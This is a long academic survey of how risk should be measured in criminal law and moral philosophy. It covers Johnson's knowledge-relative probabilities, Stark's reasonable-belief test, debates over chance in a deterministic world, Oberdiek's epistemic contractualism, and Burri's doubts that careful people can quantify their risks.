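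This explains how a near miss can be a fact about what happened and not only about what somebody thought. But the jury has to decide which facts to imagine changed and which to keep, much as it would have to decide which facts to use in calculating a probability. If it may change the cartridge, it is not obvious why it may not change the label. What jurors find easy to imagine also depends on their knowledge and experience. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, doubts that the test differs much in practice from asking whether it was reasonable to believe that the conduct was dangerous. Philosophers have since developed more exact accounts of risk as closeness to actuality.

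### Calculating from what the agent knew

Johnson thinks the theorists overlooked an answer in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have copied. The Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligence as failing to notice such a risk when one should have. Under both definitions, the jury assesses the risk partly by considering "the circumstances known to" the defendant.

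The phrase comes from Holmes, who used it as a judge in 1884 to uphold a doctor's manslaughter conviction. The doctor, Pierce, had killed a patient by keeping her in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days. Holmes wanted a standard that did not depend on Pierce's own hopes for the treatment, but he also thought it unfair to judge him by circumstances he did not know about. Herbert Wechsler, who later led the drafting of the Code, took the phrase from Holmes.

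Johnson relies heavily on the word "known", because people cannot know something false, even if they believe it. Other parts of the Code, including its definition of criminal attempts, refer instead to the circumstances as the person "believes them to be", which suggests that the drafters chose their words deliberately. According to the Code's official commentary, however, the jury should judge recklessness from the actor's perceptions, and negligence from the situation as it actually was. Robinson also reads "known" loosely, to include the false belief of the driver who thought the children were outside.

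On Johnson's reading, the jury considers only what the agent knew, which excludes false beliefs, and works out how probable the harm was given that knowledge, without relying on the agent's own estimate. This is an evidential probability, not a frequency. Johnson points out that kerosene was as poisonous in the 1850s, when it was new, as when Pierce used it in 1883. Repeating the treatment many times would have killed the same share of patients in either period. But by 1883 its dangers were widely known, so what a doctor knew was likely to support a much higher probability of harm.

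Owen did not know that his round was live, because it wasn't. But he knew that the box said "live", that he had bought it from a proper shop, and that such labels are nearly always right. Suppose that these facts made it 99% probable that the round was live. The probability that he would kill someone was then

0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099.

If the round had been live, Owen would have known it, and the figure would have been 0.10. The calculation leaves out the false belief but includes the facts that made it reasonable, and these have nearly the same effect on the result.

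The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hill v. California* (1971). Police officers went to arrest a robbery suspect called Hill and found a man alone in Hill's flat who matched his description. The man truthfully said his name was Miller and showed them identification, but they arrested him anyway. The Court held that the arrest was lawful because what the officers knew made it sufficiently probable that he was Hill. It did not base its decision on who he really was or on how confident the officers were.

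Johnson's method also deals with some ignorance that seems blameworthy. Suppose Pierce had known almost nothing about kerosene. Johnson thinks we don't need to count the facts he would have learned by looking it up. Pierce could have consulted a medical book first, which would have kept the possible benefits of the treatment and avoided the danger. So even a fairly small probability of harm, given what he knew, was not worth accepting. This argument works only if what he knew made the probability of harm appreciable. A doctor with excellent but misleading evidence that kerosene was harmless would have had no reason to look it up.

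### How objective is Johnson's probability?

The figure of 0.099 is objective in the sense that Owen could be wrong about it. If he had told the jury that the probability was one in a million, they could have replied that this did not follow from what he knew. Some theorists of probability, including de Finetti, deny that there is a correct answer of this sort, but courts assume there is whenever they review a police search.

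The figure depends on what a person knows, however, and is not a property of the pistol or the camper. For a factory worker who knew about the dummy, it would be 0, just as the bystander and the shooter had different figures for the revolver. Johnson admits that his probabilities are subjective in that they start from what one person is aware of. He removes the agent's false beliefs and bad reasoning but still assesses the risk from the agent's viewpoint. In the terms used for Parfit's distinctions, the risk is relative to the agent's evidence, if evidence consists of what a person knows, as Williamson thinks.

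So Johnson accepts the 0-or-1 argument but answers the charge that any other choice of facts is arbitrary. He chooses the facts the agent knew because the legal question is whether the agent acted wrongly, and people cannot act on facts they are unaware of. That is a good reason to use the agent's evidence rather than a bystander's. It is a weaker reason to count only what the agent knew, because people can't tell by reflection alone which of their well-founded beliefs are false.

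In Johnson's own example, Abby and Becky each leave a gun within reach of their children, and each has very good reason to think that her gun doesn't work. Abby's gun is in fact broken, but Becky's works. Suppose their reasons make it 90% probable that each gun is broken. Abby knows that hers is broken, so for her the probability that it works is 0. Becky doesn't know that hers is broken, so for her the probability is 0.1. Johnson calls the effect slight, but the difference between 0 and 0.1 can matter a great deal when the harm is a child's death. If there is a 20% probability that a child will pick up a working gun and shoot someone, Becky has imposed a 2% risk and Abby none, although they had the same reasons and did the same thing.

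One could reply that a belief with a 10% probability of being false is not knowledge. Abby's advantage would then disappear, but the jury would have to decide how much certainty knowledge requires. Johnson considers using justified beliefs instead, each weighted by how strongly the evidence supports it. This would treat the two women alike, but he rejects it because he expects jurors to treat any justified belief as certain. That is a practical objection, not a reason to think that Abby imposed less risk.

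His method can also fail when a belief does not rest on other things the person knows. If a police officer is convinced that she smells marijuana and is right, she may know that it is there. Johnson concedes that if she is wrong, she may have no other knowledge to rely on.

Johnson's account still relies partly on the reasonable person. Nobody can list everything Knoller knew about dogs, so Johnson would let the jury presume that she knew what people in her community generally know, unless she could show otherwise. The presumption is about what she actually knew, not what she ought to have known. But few defendants will be able to rebut it, so the jury will often have to rely on what an ordinary person knows.

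### When the fear of harm is unreasonable

A belief-based test of recklessness seems too lenient towards people who foolishly see no danger, but it can also be too harsh on people who foolishly imagine danger. Robinson imagines a law professor who, after seeing violence on television, takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, believing that he is exposing them to serious danger. When he arrives, he learns that the violence is all in Ramallah and that his children were never at risk. Robinson assumes that most people would not want to convict him of reckless endangerment, but a test based on his own belief would make him guilty.

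Stark considers two ways to avoid such results. One is to require that somebody was actually exposed to harm. The defendant in the English case *Parker* relied on this idea. He was a lodger who set fire to a sofa, hoping the council would rehouse the woman he lodged with. He argued that he had not endangered the lives of the neighbours in the adjoining house, because they were out. The argument failed because English law required only that he was reckless about whether the fire would endanger life.

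Stark thinks the law was right to reject it. Suppose that Parker believed the neighbours might be in, and that someone else, Barker, set an identical fire with identical beliefs while her neighbours really were at home. It would be odd to convict only Barker, since the difference between them was luck. There is also no sharp line between a danger and a mere possibility of danger. If there was a 10% probability that the neighbours were at home, and a 50% probability that the fire would kill them if they were, the probability of killing them was simply

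0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

Stark prefers to say that people are reckless only if they *reasonably* believe that they are exposing others to a risk. He once accepted Johnson's method but now thinks it may be impractical, because it is often hard to establish whether a belief was true. He imagines that Parker wrongly thought his neighbours were retired and usually at home on weekday afternoons. Johnson's method would remove that belief, and Stark suggests that Parker might then not count as reckless. This seems too quick, because if Parker had often seen them at home on weekdays, that fact would stay in the calculation and could keep the probability high. But Stark is right that a jury may find it easier to ask whether Parker's belief was reasonable than to remove all his false beliefs.

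To see what the requirement changes, suppose Owen's cousin Leo fires a transparent plastic water pistol at the tent. He is convinced that it shoots bullets, despite how it looks.

| Account | Owen, with the dummy cartridge | Leo, with the water pistol |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, Ferzan and Morse | Culpable | Equally culpable, if he expected the same danger |
| Hurd | Did no wrong | Did no wrong |
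| Westen | Endangered the camper, if a live round was easily possible | Endangered nobody |
| Johnson | Imposed a risk of about 10% | Imposed almost no risk |
| Stark | Reckless | Not reckless |

Alexander and Ferzan can reply that Leo made the same choice as Owen and showed the same lack of concern for the camper. Stark concedes that acquitting people like Leo is a little unjust if we care only about moral culpability, but he thinks other things matter in a legal system too. If any harmless act could be a crime because of what someone believed while doing it, the police would have to pry into people's minds. Courts would also lack the usual evidence, since we normally infer that people knew an act was dangerous from the fact that it looked dangerous. Leo's act looked like a joke, so unless he confessed, a jury would have little evidence of what he believed.

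People can also exaggerate a danger that is real. Stark describes Carrie, who drives past a school at 50 miles per hour in a 30 zone and believes that she may well kill a child. Her estimate is unreasonably high, because the children are obviously indoors. But it would still have been reasonable to think that speeding there carried a substantial risk of killing someone, and she had no excuse for taking that risk. Stark would count her as reckless about this lower risk. Sally thinks that driving at the speed limit is extremely likely to kill someone, does it anyway, and kills a man who steps out of a hidden alley. Stark would not convict her of a homicide offence that requires recklessness, because the risk she could reasonably have seen was one that drivers may take.

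The law professor is harder to judge. Stark says the answer depends partly on how well known the geography of Israel is, and so on whether it was reasonable to fear that the violence might reach Tel Aviv. That is very close to asking what a reasonable person knows about Presa Canarios, which Alexander thought had no principled answer. Stark accepts that his standard is vague but thinks this matters less when vagueness can only help the defendant. Alexander and Ferzan's rule would convict everyone his would, and sometimes people his would acquit.

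## Whether chance can exist in a deterministic world (1980 to now)

Perry and the critics of objective risk in criminal law both assume that if determinism is true, the only probabilities in the world itself are 0 and 1. Many philosophers of science disagree. If they are right, the sleeper in the revolver case may have faced a real risk of one in six even in a deterministic world, whatever anyone knew.

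### Lewis's Principal Principle

Lewis connected chance to credence through a rule he called the Principal Principle. Suppose you are certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon today. Your credence that it will land heads should then be 50%. It should stay at 50% even if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as you somehow remain certain about the chance. The record matters only as a clue to the chance, and you already know the chance. In symbols,

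C(A | X and E) = x.

Here A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is the rest of your evidence. C stands for the credences a reasonable person would have before any evidence. The rule applies only if E is "admissible", meaning that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. The record of earlier tosses is admissible, but a report from someone who saw the noon toss land is not.

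The principle also guides people who are unsure of the chance. In Lewis's example, you have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

Lewis thought that facts about the past, however detailed, are admissible, as is information about how chances depend on the past. It follows that the chance of an outcome at a given moment equals the credence of a reasonable person who knows the laws and everything that has happened so far. In a deterministic world, that credence would always be 0 or 1.

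The physics of a coin toss shows why. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, describes a simplified toss in which the outcome depends only on how fast the coin rises and how fast it turns. If it leaves the hand at U metres per second and turns r times a second, then by the time it falls back to the same height it has made

2Ur ÷ g turns,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A coin that leaves the hand at 2.45 metres per second is in the air for half a second. If it starts tails up and turns 38 times a second, it makes 19 full turns and lands tails. If it turns 39 times a second, it makes 19½ turns and lands heads. Anyone who knew the two speeds could be certain of the result. If these laws were the whole story, Lewis would say that the chance of heads was 0 or 1 once the coin had left the hand, and that it could not also be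 50%.

### Schaffer's defence of Lewis

Schaffer's *Deterministic Chance?* (2007) defends Lewis's conclusion by arguing that a number counts as a chance only if it guides reasonable belief, belongs to a possible outcome, and follows from the laws of nature. Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) sets out Schaffer's argument from each of these conditions, then rejects all of these arguments.

The argument from belief is the one just given. The argument from possibility is that an outcome can have a chance above 0 only if it could happen given the actual laws and past. If determinism is true, only one future is compatible with both. So if the coin lands tails, heads was impossible all along and had a chance of 0. The remaining argument is that deterministic laws, combined with the past, imply which outcomes occur but don't imply any chances between 0 and 1.

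Schaffer can still accept the probabilities that gamblers and weather forecasters use, because he thinks they describe what people can reasonably believe when they lack the details. These probabilities would be enough for Zimmerman, whose view of obligation needs only probabilities based on evidence, but not for Finkelstein, who thinks a risk can harm people regardless of the evidence.

Carl Hoefer replies that the argument from belief misuses Lewis's principle. A full description of the toss reveals the outcome directly, as the witness's report does, rather than by revealing its chance, so it is inadmissible by Lewis's own definition. Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, similarly trace Lewis's conclusion to his decision to count every detail of the past as admissible, however hard it would be to discover, which the principle itself does not require.

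Schaffer has a good challenge for anyone who drops that requirement. Suppose you know that the coin is turning 38 times a second, but you still have 50% credence in heads because that is supposedly the chance. You would then think 50 pence a fair price for a bet that pays a pound if the coin lands heads, even though you could work out that you were bound to lose. Handfield and Wilson answer that people who know a more detailed chance should follow it instead. This avoids the losing bet, but it also means that the 50% figure should guide only people who lack the details.

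Handfield and Wilson also argue from how people use probabilities. Geneticists and casino owners rely on them without waiting for physicists to decide whether determinism is true. If chances between 0 and 1 required indeterminism, the success of these probabilities would be strong evidence that physics is indeterministic, and nobody thinks their success is evidence of that kind. Schaffer could reply that well-founded credences would be just as useful.

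Glynn adds an argument about causes, which matters for risk because we often say that a dangerous act raises the chance of an injury. One way to test this is to compare the chance of the injury given the act with its chance given no act. For the revolver, the second of these is

chance of (a shot and no pull of the trigger) ÷ chance of no pull of the trigger.

If the shooter was always going to pull the trigger, the denominator is 0 and the comparison is meaningless. Nobody in a deterministic world could then raise the chance of anything. A defender of Schaffer could instead ask what the chance would have been if the shooter had not pulled the trigger. That comparison makes sense, but the round was out of line, so the chance of a shot was 0 either way and the shooter did not raise it.

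### Chance as part of the best summary

Lewis's opponents could use his own theory of laws to reconcile chance with determinism. He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the best summary of everything that ever happens. The best summary is the one that best balances simplicity, information and fit, where fit is the probability the summary gives to the actual course of events. The chance of an event is the probability that the summary's probabilistic laws give it.

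Barry Loewer argued in 2001 that this summary would include probabilities even if the basic laws were deterministic. According to Glynn, Loewer had in mind a set of statements from David Albert: Newton's laws of motion, the claim that the universe began in a very orderly state, and a uniform probability distribution over the exact ways its particles could have started out. These few statements together imply the laws of statistical mechanics, which derive the behaviour of heat and gases from the motion of particles. *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective* (Frigg and Hoefer, 2010) gives the example of a gas confined to the left half of a container. Statistical mechanics gives the probability that the gas will spread through the rest, while assuming that every particle obeys deterministic laws.

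Schaffer objects that a summary containing Newton's laws and the exact starting position and velocity of every particle would be more informative, because it would imply every detail of history without using probabilities. Hoefer asks whether listing these positions and velocities would make the summary infinitely more complex or add only one statement, and finds no answer in Lewis's account. Glynn says that the list is less informative than it seems, because it implies what happens in each particular toss but not what to expect from tosses in general. That is a good reply if the summary is for people, who usually know only what kind of situation they are in. An all-knowing intelligence would not need general expectations, so Glynn's reply depends on the summary's users having limited knowledge.

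*Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) quotes in a footnote later work by Frigg and Hoefer, who go further and say that rules about probability from genetics, mechanical engineering or meteorology belong in the summary as much as rules about particles do. This gives Finkelstein a partial answer to Perry, who saw nothing special about any reference class except the narrowest. A death rate could count as a chance if it belonged to a simple and informative summary, which would rule out many arbitrary classes. But the rate for workers who have never smoked and the rate for workers with the gene variant might both qualify, and Ana and the company would still cite different figures.

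### Chance at different levels of description

Glynn's own proposal is that an event can have several chances at once. He imagines crossing two pea plants, each with one dominant and one recessive version of the genes for shape and colour. Round peas and yellow peas are dominant, so by Mendel's laws the chance that an offspring has round, green peas is

3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

If the particles in the plants obey deterministic laws, the laws of physics give the same outcome a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn sees no contradiction. Chances are already relative to a time, as in Lewis's labyrinth, and Glynn argues that they are also relative to a level of description, such as genes or particles. The chance at each level follows from the past and the laws of that level.

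Glynn can also use this to answer the argument from possibility. Round, green peas may be impossible given the laws of physics and the positions of the particles, but Mendel's laws do not rule them out. He thinks ordinary talk of chance requires only this kind of possibility, since a forecaster can give a hurricane a 35% chance of reaching Florida without having any opinion about determinism.

A coin toss has several levels too. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, report 350,757 tosses by 48 people. They were testing a physical model which predicts that coins wobble in the air and so spend slightly more time with their starting side up. The coins landed on that side in 50.8% of tosses, although they landed heads almost exactly half the time overall. The bias also varied between people. One person's coins landed on their starting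 side in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses. If we treat these frequencies as good estimates of the chances, a single toss has at least four:

| Description of the toss | Chance of heads |
|---|---|
| Someone tosses a coin by hand | 0.500 |
| Someone tosses a coin by hand, starting tails up | 0.492 |
| The person with the strongest bias tosses it, starting tails up | 0.399 |
| It starts tails up, rises at 2.45 metres per second and turns 38 times a second without wobbling | 0 |

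All four descriptions could be true of the same toss.

List and Pivato use a simple deterministic system to try to answer a critic who might say that every figure above the last row only reflects ignorance of the speeds. The system's state is a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most ½, the next number is twice as large. Otherwise, the next number is 2 minus twice the current one. Starting from 1/7, the sequence is 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on. If we write A for each number up to ½ and B for each larger one, this becomes A, A, B, B, A. Each number determines the next, but someone who sees only the letters so far can never be certain of the next letter. After an A, for example, the next letter is A if the hidden number was at most ¼, and B if it was larger.

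Even someone who knew every letter so far could not work out the next one. List and Pivato use this to separate chance from ignorance. A probability reflects only a person's ignorance if it becomes 0 or 1 once that person learns the whole past at the relevant level. If that past still leaves the outcome open, the probability can be a real chance at that level. They think that using the hidden number to discuss the chance of a letter is a mistake because it mixes two levels.

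Their argument shows that the next letter is open, but not that its chance is ½. They admit that other chances would also be consistent with the sequences of letters, though equal chances are the most natural.

Gallow offers a better explanation of the figure for coins. The speeds that produce heads alternate closely with those that produce tails, so almost any reasonable credences about the speed lead to a credence of about 50% in heads. Exceptions include being nearly certain that the coin will turn exactly 38 times a second. Gallow therefore starts from the credences that a reasonable person would have before seeing any evidence, and concludes that chance in a deterministic world is partly physical and partly a matter of ignorance. He illustrates the physical part with a casino that uses a loaded die. The casino could not defend the die as fair by saying that nobody knew about the weight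 inside it.

### Chance as the best possible judgment

Richard Bradley (2022) defines the chance of an event as the credence of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible about the relevant facts. Nobody needs to actually have that credence, because the facts determine what it would be. Stefánsson explains this account and uses it to defend the idea that risk can be a harm.

The result depends on what "possible" means in "best possible judgment". If someone could predict a toss perfectly, the best possible judgment would be certain, and the chance would be 0 or 1. Gallow describes a machine, built by Persi Diaconis and colleagues, that controls a toss so precisely that the coin always lands on the side that was up at the start. The best possible judgment about that toss is close to certain. For a toss by hand, it is less clear whether the ideal reasoner may use a high-speed camera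 and a fast computer. If so, the chance of heads may be close to 0 or 1 once the coin is in the air. If the reasoner must judge before the toss from facts about the coin and the person's habits, the chance may be close to ½. Bradley's account can therefore allow intermediate chances in a deterministic world only if there are limits to what the ideal reasoner can find out.

### Which level fixes what the victim is owed

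If an event can have several chances, the sleeper's problem is that there are too many objective risks rather than none. List and Pivato discuss a similar case, in which a gambler throws two dice behind a barrier. Before the throw, the chance of two ones is 1/36. Once the dice have landed, it is 0 or 1 even at the level of dice and tables, and an onlooker who still says 1/36 is only expressing ignorance. The stopped revolver is like the landed dice, because at any level that specifies which chamber is in line, the chance of a shot is 0 before the shooter pulls the trigger.

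To get 1/6, we need a coarser description that includes the loaded gun and the shooter's spin of the cylinder but omits where the round stopped. List and Pivato's model allows such descriptions, but the obvious reason to choose this one is that it matches what the shooter knew.

Handfield and Wilson reach a similar conclusion about poker. The order of the deck is fixed before anyone deals, but they still think it is right to speak of a player's chance of winning. If 9 of 46 unseen cards would win the hand, the chance that the next card wins it is 9/46, or about 20%. They suggest that the relevant chance depends on what people could find out by the methods in use, and the rules of poker forbid looking through the deck. No such rule stopped the shooter from opening the cylinder. The chance was 0 if we count what the shooter could have learned by looking, and 1/6 if we count only what someone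 can know while firing without looking. Parfit's phrase "the available evidence" raised the same difficulty.

List and Pivato would reply that once we have chosen a level, people can be wrong about the chances at that level. A shooter can't reduce the risk by feeling lucky, for example. A chance can also differ from everybody's evidence. Suppose an unknown fault in the revolver made the round stop in line with the barrel half the time. At the level of the gun's mechanism, the chance of a shot before the spin would be ½, although everyone's evidence supported 1/6. However, List and Pivato don't claim that the level itself is objective, so the choice of level might depend on someone's point of view even if the chance at that level doesn't.

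The same problem arises in Thomson's light switch case. On accounts based on levels, her high probability of a burn, which left out the neighbour's position, could be a real chance. So could the figure of 0, because it comes from a more detailed description. These accounts do not specify which description should settle whether the man acted wrongly.

Choosing between levels requires a moral argument. Glynn finds it plausible that someone who knew all the laws and the entire past of a deterministic world should follow the most detailed chance. Such a person would not fear for the sleeper's life. So if permissibility depends on what a fully informed person would advise, the risk was 0, even if the coarser chances are real. But if the sleeper has a claim against other people gambling with the sleeper's life, a description that leaves out the position of the round seems more relevant, because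 the shooter didn't know where the round was.

The purpose of a rule might also favour one level of description. Robinson's speed limits depend on whether children are outside, which drivers can usually see. This is a sensible way to choose a description, but it depends on what drivers in general can notice rather than on what any one driver believes, so it replaces the agent's point of view with a shared one.

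### What real indeterminism would change

Physicists have not settled whether the basic laws are deterministic. Glynn notes that the laws are not deterministic on the standard interpretations of quantum mechanics. Bohmian mechanics, a rival theory, gives the same probabilities for experiments, but in this theory hidden facts determine every outcome. Handfield and Wilson explain that nobody can measure these facts with unlimited accuracy, so the experiments look random to everyone.

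Suppose the standard interpretations are right, and replace the revolver with a gun that fires if a particular radioactive atom decays in the next 2 minutes and 38 seconds. The atom has a half-life of ten minutes, which means that it has a 50% chance of decaying in any ten-minute period that it reaches intact. As 2 minutes and 38 seconds is about 2.63 minutes, the chance that the gun fires is

1 − 2^(−2.63/10) ≈ 1/6.

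The shooter points the gun at the sleeper and switches it on. The atom does not decay, and the shooter takes the gun away. This time, even someone who knew the whole past and all the laws would have put the probability of a shot at 1/6 when the shooter switched the gun on, so we do not need to choose a level or measure the chance at an earlier time.

If all the facts count, including what happens later, the probability is still 0, because the atom did not decay. Indeterminism helps only those who measure risk using just the facts up to the time of the act. They would have to explain why later facts don't count, perhaps by saying that nothing had yet settled whether the atom would decay.

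Indeterminism would also leave many everyday risks close to 0 or 1 at the most detailed level. Lewis treated a coin toss as truly chancy, but Gallow thinks the coin-tossing machine shows that quantum effects are far too small to make the chance of heads ½. Glynn makes a similar point about his peas. By Mendel's laws, the chance that the offspring does *not* have round, green peas is 13/16. Suppose the state of the particles leaves only an astronomically small quantum chance of this outcome. Glynn argues that it would be bizarre if the figure of 13/16 depended on that remote possibility and dropped to 0 without it.

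Small quantum effects can matter more when they have time to grow. In List and Pivato's number system, the gap between two nearby starting points typically doubles at each step, so a gap of one part in 10^30 becomes large after about 100 steps. Quantum chance may therefore contribute more to an illness that develops over decades than to a shot fired in a fraction of a second.

Radiation is the clearest real example. In McCarthy's case of Jones, the hospital visitor, whether a particle damages a particular cell may be a matter of chance. If so, Perry's argument from determinism would not apply to her case, though Adler's doubt that such a risk is bad in itself would remain.

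A real chance can also differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose a supplier has mislabelled the atom, and its half-life is ten years instead of ten minutes. The chance that the gun fires is then only about one in three million, although the shooter has good evidence that it is one in six. This is like Perry's example of an act that seems risky on the evidence but carries no objective risk. Many people would condemn the shooter just as strongly as before. If they also think the shooter wrongs the sleeper just as seriously, they are relying on the shooter's evidence rather than the chance.

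Suppose the label was right, but physicists later prove that Bohmian mechanics is true. That would mean hidden facts had already settled that the atom would not decay in time, so the chance of a shot at the most detailed level was 0. It is hard to believe that this discovery would remove the sleeper's complaint. Someone who thinks the complaint depends on chance could say that the relevant chance is still 1/6, the chance at a level that leaves out the hidden facts. They would then have to justify choosing that level, and the most natural justification is that nobody could have known the hidden facts.

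## The reasonable person's evidence as the standard (2009–2022)

If the sleeper's complaint depends on what people could have known, we still have to decide how much the shooter should have found out before firing. In negligence cases, courts compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek gives the reasonable person a moral role in *Imposing Risk* (2017), which follows his earlier work on a right against risk. He had begun publishing that work by 2009.

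### Between belief and frequency

Oberdiek wants an account of risk that people can use when deciding what to do and that also shows when they have judged a danger badly. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for the online law journal Jotwell in 2018, explains why Oberdiek thinks the usual accounts each do only one of these things. People can easily consult their own beliefs, but an account based on beliefs would excuse Beth, the drunk driver, for feeling safe. An account based on frequencies could show that she was wrong, but she couldn't tell which reference class to use.

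Simons adds that tort lawyers know the second problem well, because it affects which injuries count as foreseeable. A subway employee who pushes a passenger into a carriage is extremely unlikely to injure someone far down the platform, unless we add that the passenger is carrying dynamite.

Oberdiek's solution is "epistemic contractualism". Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is permissible if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Oberdiek applies a similar test to factual descriptions. He argues that people have a moral duty to describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to those exposed. The description should draw on the evidence a reasonable person would have had after taking reasonable care to investigate. Because moral rules have to guide people with ordinary abilities, the duty to investigate has limits. Oberdiek therefore rejects Thomson's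 view that the man at the light switch ought to have left it alone, since no reasonable amount of checking would have revealed the wiring.

This lets Oberdiek answer Alexander's objection that it is arbitrary to count some facts and leave out others. Which facts to count is a moral question, and some choices are easier to defend to the people in danger. How carefully people should investigate depends on how dangerous the act is, which the investigation is supposed to reveal, but they can avoid circularity by starting with a rough idea of the danger. For example, someone about to fire at a tent already knows enough to look inside first, while there is no reason to open up the wall before turning on a hall light.

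The duty to investigate causes more trouble when the investigation would have been reassuring. A reasonable person who had to fire the revolver would first open the cylinder and see that the round was out of line. If the size of the risk depends on the evidence a reasonable person *would have gathered*, the shooter imposed no risk, because of a check the shooter never made. Oberdiek could avoid this by counting unmade checks only when they would have revealed a danger, and otherwise using the evidence the shooter actually had. That rule is lopsided in favour of the person the gun is pointed at, but so is another part of his account.

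### How grave is the gravest description?

Several descriptions of a risk may fit the reasonable person's evidence. Oberdiek's rule is that "risks must be given their gravest characterization", because otherwise the people exposed could object that the description understates their danger. In his example of coal mining in West Virginia, a mine owner should consider the risk to coal miners, not the lower risk to people who live in coal country. Suppose a county has 50,000 residents, 1,000 of them work in the mine, and accidents there kill two miners a year. The annual risk of death from these accidents is 1 in 500 for miners and 1 in 25,000 for residents overall. Both figures are correct, but the second is lower because it includes 49,000 residents who don't work in the mine.

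Simons agrees about the miners but asks how far the rule extends. Inattentive miners face a higher risk than miners in general, and so do miners who already have health problems or choose not to use safety equipment. The reasonable person's evidence excludes some higher-risk descriptions, such as one that mentions a heart defect no doctor could have detected, but it doesn't rule out descriptions like these, since any mine owner knows that some miners are inattentive or unwell.

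The rule also gives odd results if we use it to calculate probabilities. Suppose the company that exposed Ana knew about the gene variant, which 500 of its 10,000 workers carried, but had not tested anyone. The gravest description that might fit any given worker is "carrier", with a death rate of 1 in 50. If the company used that figure for everybody, it would expect

10,000 × 1/50 = 200 deaths,

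although its evidence supports only 40. The rule makes more sense as a requirement about justification. The company should be able to defend the vapour to carriers, at 1 in 50, without having to believe that every worker is one.

Simons also objects that the rule assumes we can separate the people who impose risks from the people who bear them. On the road, most people do both. If every driver had to describe the danger to others as gravely as possible, they might all have to give up journeys they would gladly allow one another. Simons thinks the rule has more force for a pedestrian who never drives and gets only the danger. But Oberdiek would need an account of how to share risks fairly to justify treating that pedestrian differently from a driver, and the book largely leaves this out.

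Oberdiek has a partial reply to the charge that his view would forbid too much. He says we should judge a risky act together with every other activity that has the same "risk profile". Amish farmers may want nothing to do with cars, but they impose risks of their own, and probably could not reasonably reject a general principle allowing activities with similar risks and benefits. Simons finds this promising but suspects that it lets the benefits to some people outweigh the dangers to others, which Oberdiek opposes elsewhere in his book.

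Simons also objects that Oberdiek never argues for holding people responsible only when they are at fault. Oberdiek reasons that rules about risk must guide action, so they cannot depend on facts the agent cannot find out. But a rule can require people to pay for the damage they cause without implying that they should have acted differently. Tort law already imposes this kind of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, some injuries by animals, and manufacturing defects.

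On McCarthy's view, too, Mustard could permissibly serve the poisonous mushrooms and still owe Plum compensation. The reasonable person's evidence may therefore determine whether Mustard was permitted to serve them without determining what compensation he owes Plum.

Oberdiek thinks an impermissible risk wrongs the people exposed to it, even if they stay safe and never find out, because it takes away some of their safe options, as a hidden trap takes away the option of stepping safely in a certain place. Simons replies with the case of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, and none of the patient's choices affect how likely this is. The patient has a serious complaint, which seems to be about the danger of dying rather than about having fewer safe options. Rowe counts Oberdiek's kind of risk as subjective because it depends on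 a reasonable person's evidence, and denies that such a risk can harm anyone.

### Letting communities decide what is trivial

In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) holds that to risk harming people is to make harm to them more likely in a "non-trivial" sense. She uses frequencies to judge how likely the harm is. Whether the increase is trivial also depends on how severe the harm would be and on a judgment about its importance, which communities make differently. A community that enjoys risk may tolerate an activity that a more cautious one considers too dangerous. Placani therefore keeps the frequency and says that whether it is high enough to matter depends partly on people's values, whereas Oberdiek uses a moral argument to help choose the probability itself.

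The account explains why two towns could agree on the accident figures for a street race and disagree about whether the race is risky. It is less attractive when a community's standards are bad. If everyone else in Adam's town tolerated drunk driving, it would be strange to conclude that Beth had exposed him to only a trivial risk. Placani offers the account as a working definition without defending it at length, then concentrates on cases in which people endanger others without their consent and intend to harm them. Local tolerance seems less important in those cases.

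Even there she needs a reference class, because she assumes that an act of this kind is wrong only if it really makes harm more likely. The attacker who aimed an empty pistol thought it was loaded. Empty pistols never fire, but pistols aimed with intent to kill often do. On her account, we must use the second frequency to conclude that he wrongly imposed a risk, but community standards about how much risk to tolerate give no basis for choosing between the two.

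### When a careful person has no number to give

Oberdiek and Placani assume that somebody can say roughly how large a risk is. Burri thinks conscientious people usually cannot do so for their own acts. She imagines that you own a pit bull called Faustus and want to know how much risk walking him imposes on others. You use national accident statistics, the number of dogs and a guess at how long people walk them to estimate that there are 1.37 accidents per million hours of walking. But Faustus belongs to a breed with a dangerous reputation, and you live in a crowded city. On the other hand, he is good-natured and nearly always on a leash, and you have a lot of experience with dogs.

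You could look for studies of each factor, but the search might never end, and you would have to repeat it for driving and for barbecues. You could also guess. Burri describes an owner who multiplies the figure by ten for the breed and by two for the city, then divides it by five for experience and by two each for the dog's temperament and the leash:

1.37 × (10 × 2) ÷ (5 × 2 × 2) = 1.37.

After all that guessing, the estimate is the national average again. Burri says good evidence might show that the breed makes an accident 1,000 times more likely, which would raise the estimate to 137 per million. The remaining option is to use the average unadjusted, but that gives the risk of a typical walk rather than of yours.

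Burri argues that this is more than a practical problem. Even an ideal reasoner who had read every study would know of factors that nobody had measured, and would usually decline to give a figure or even a narrow range. This differs from the reference-class problem, because Burri is willing to assume that the right class for your walk includes every factor the reasoner considers relevant. But nobody has collected data on that class. So if permissibility depended on the size of the risk each person imposes, there would often be no answer to whether you may walk your dog, which is hard to believe.

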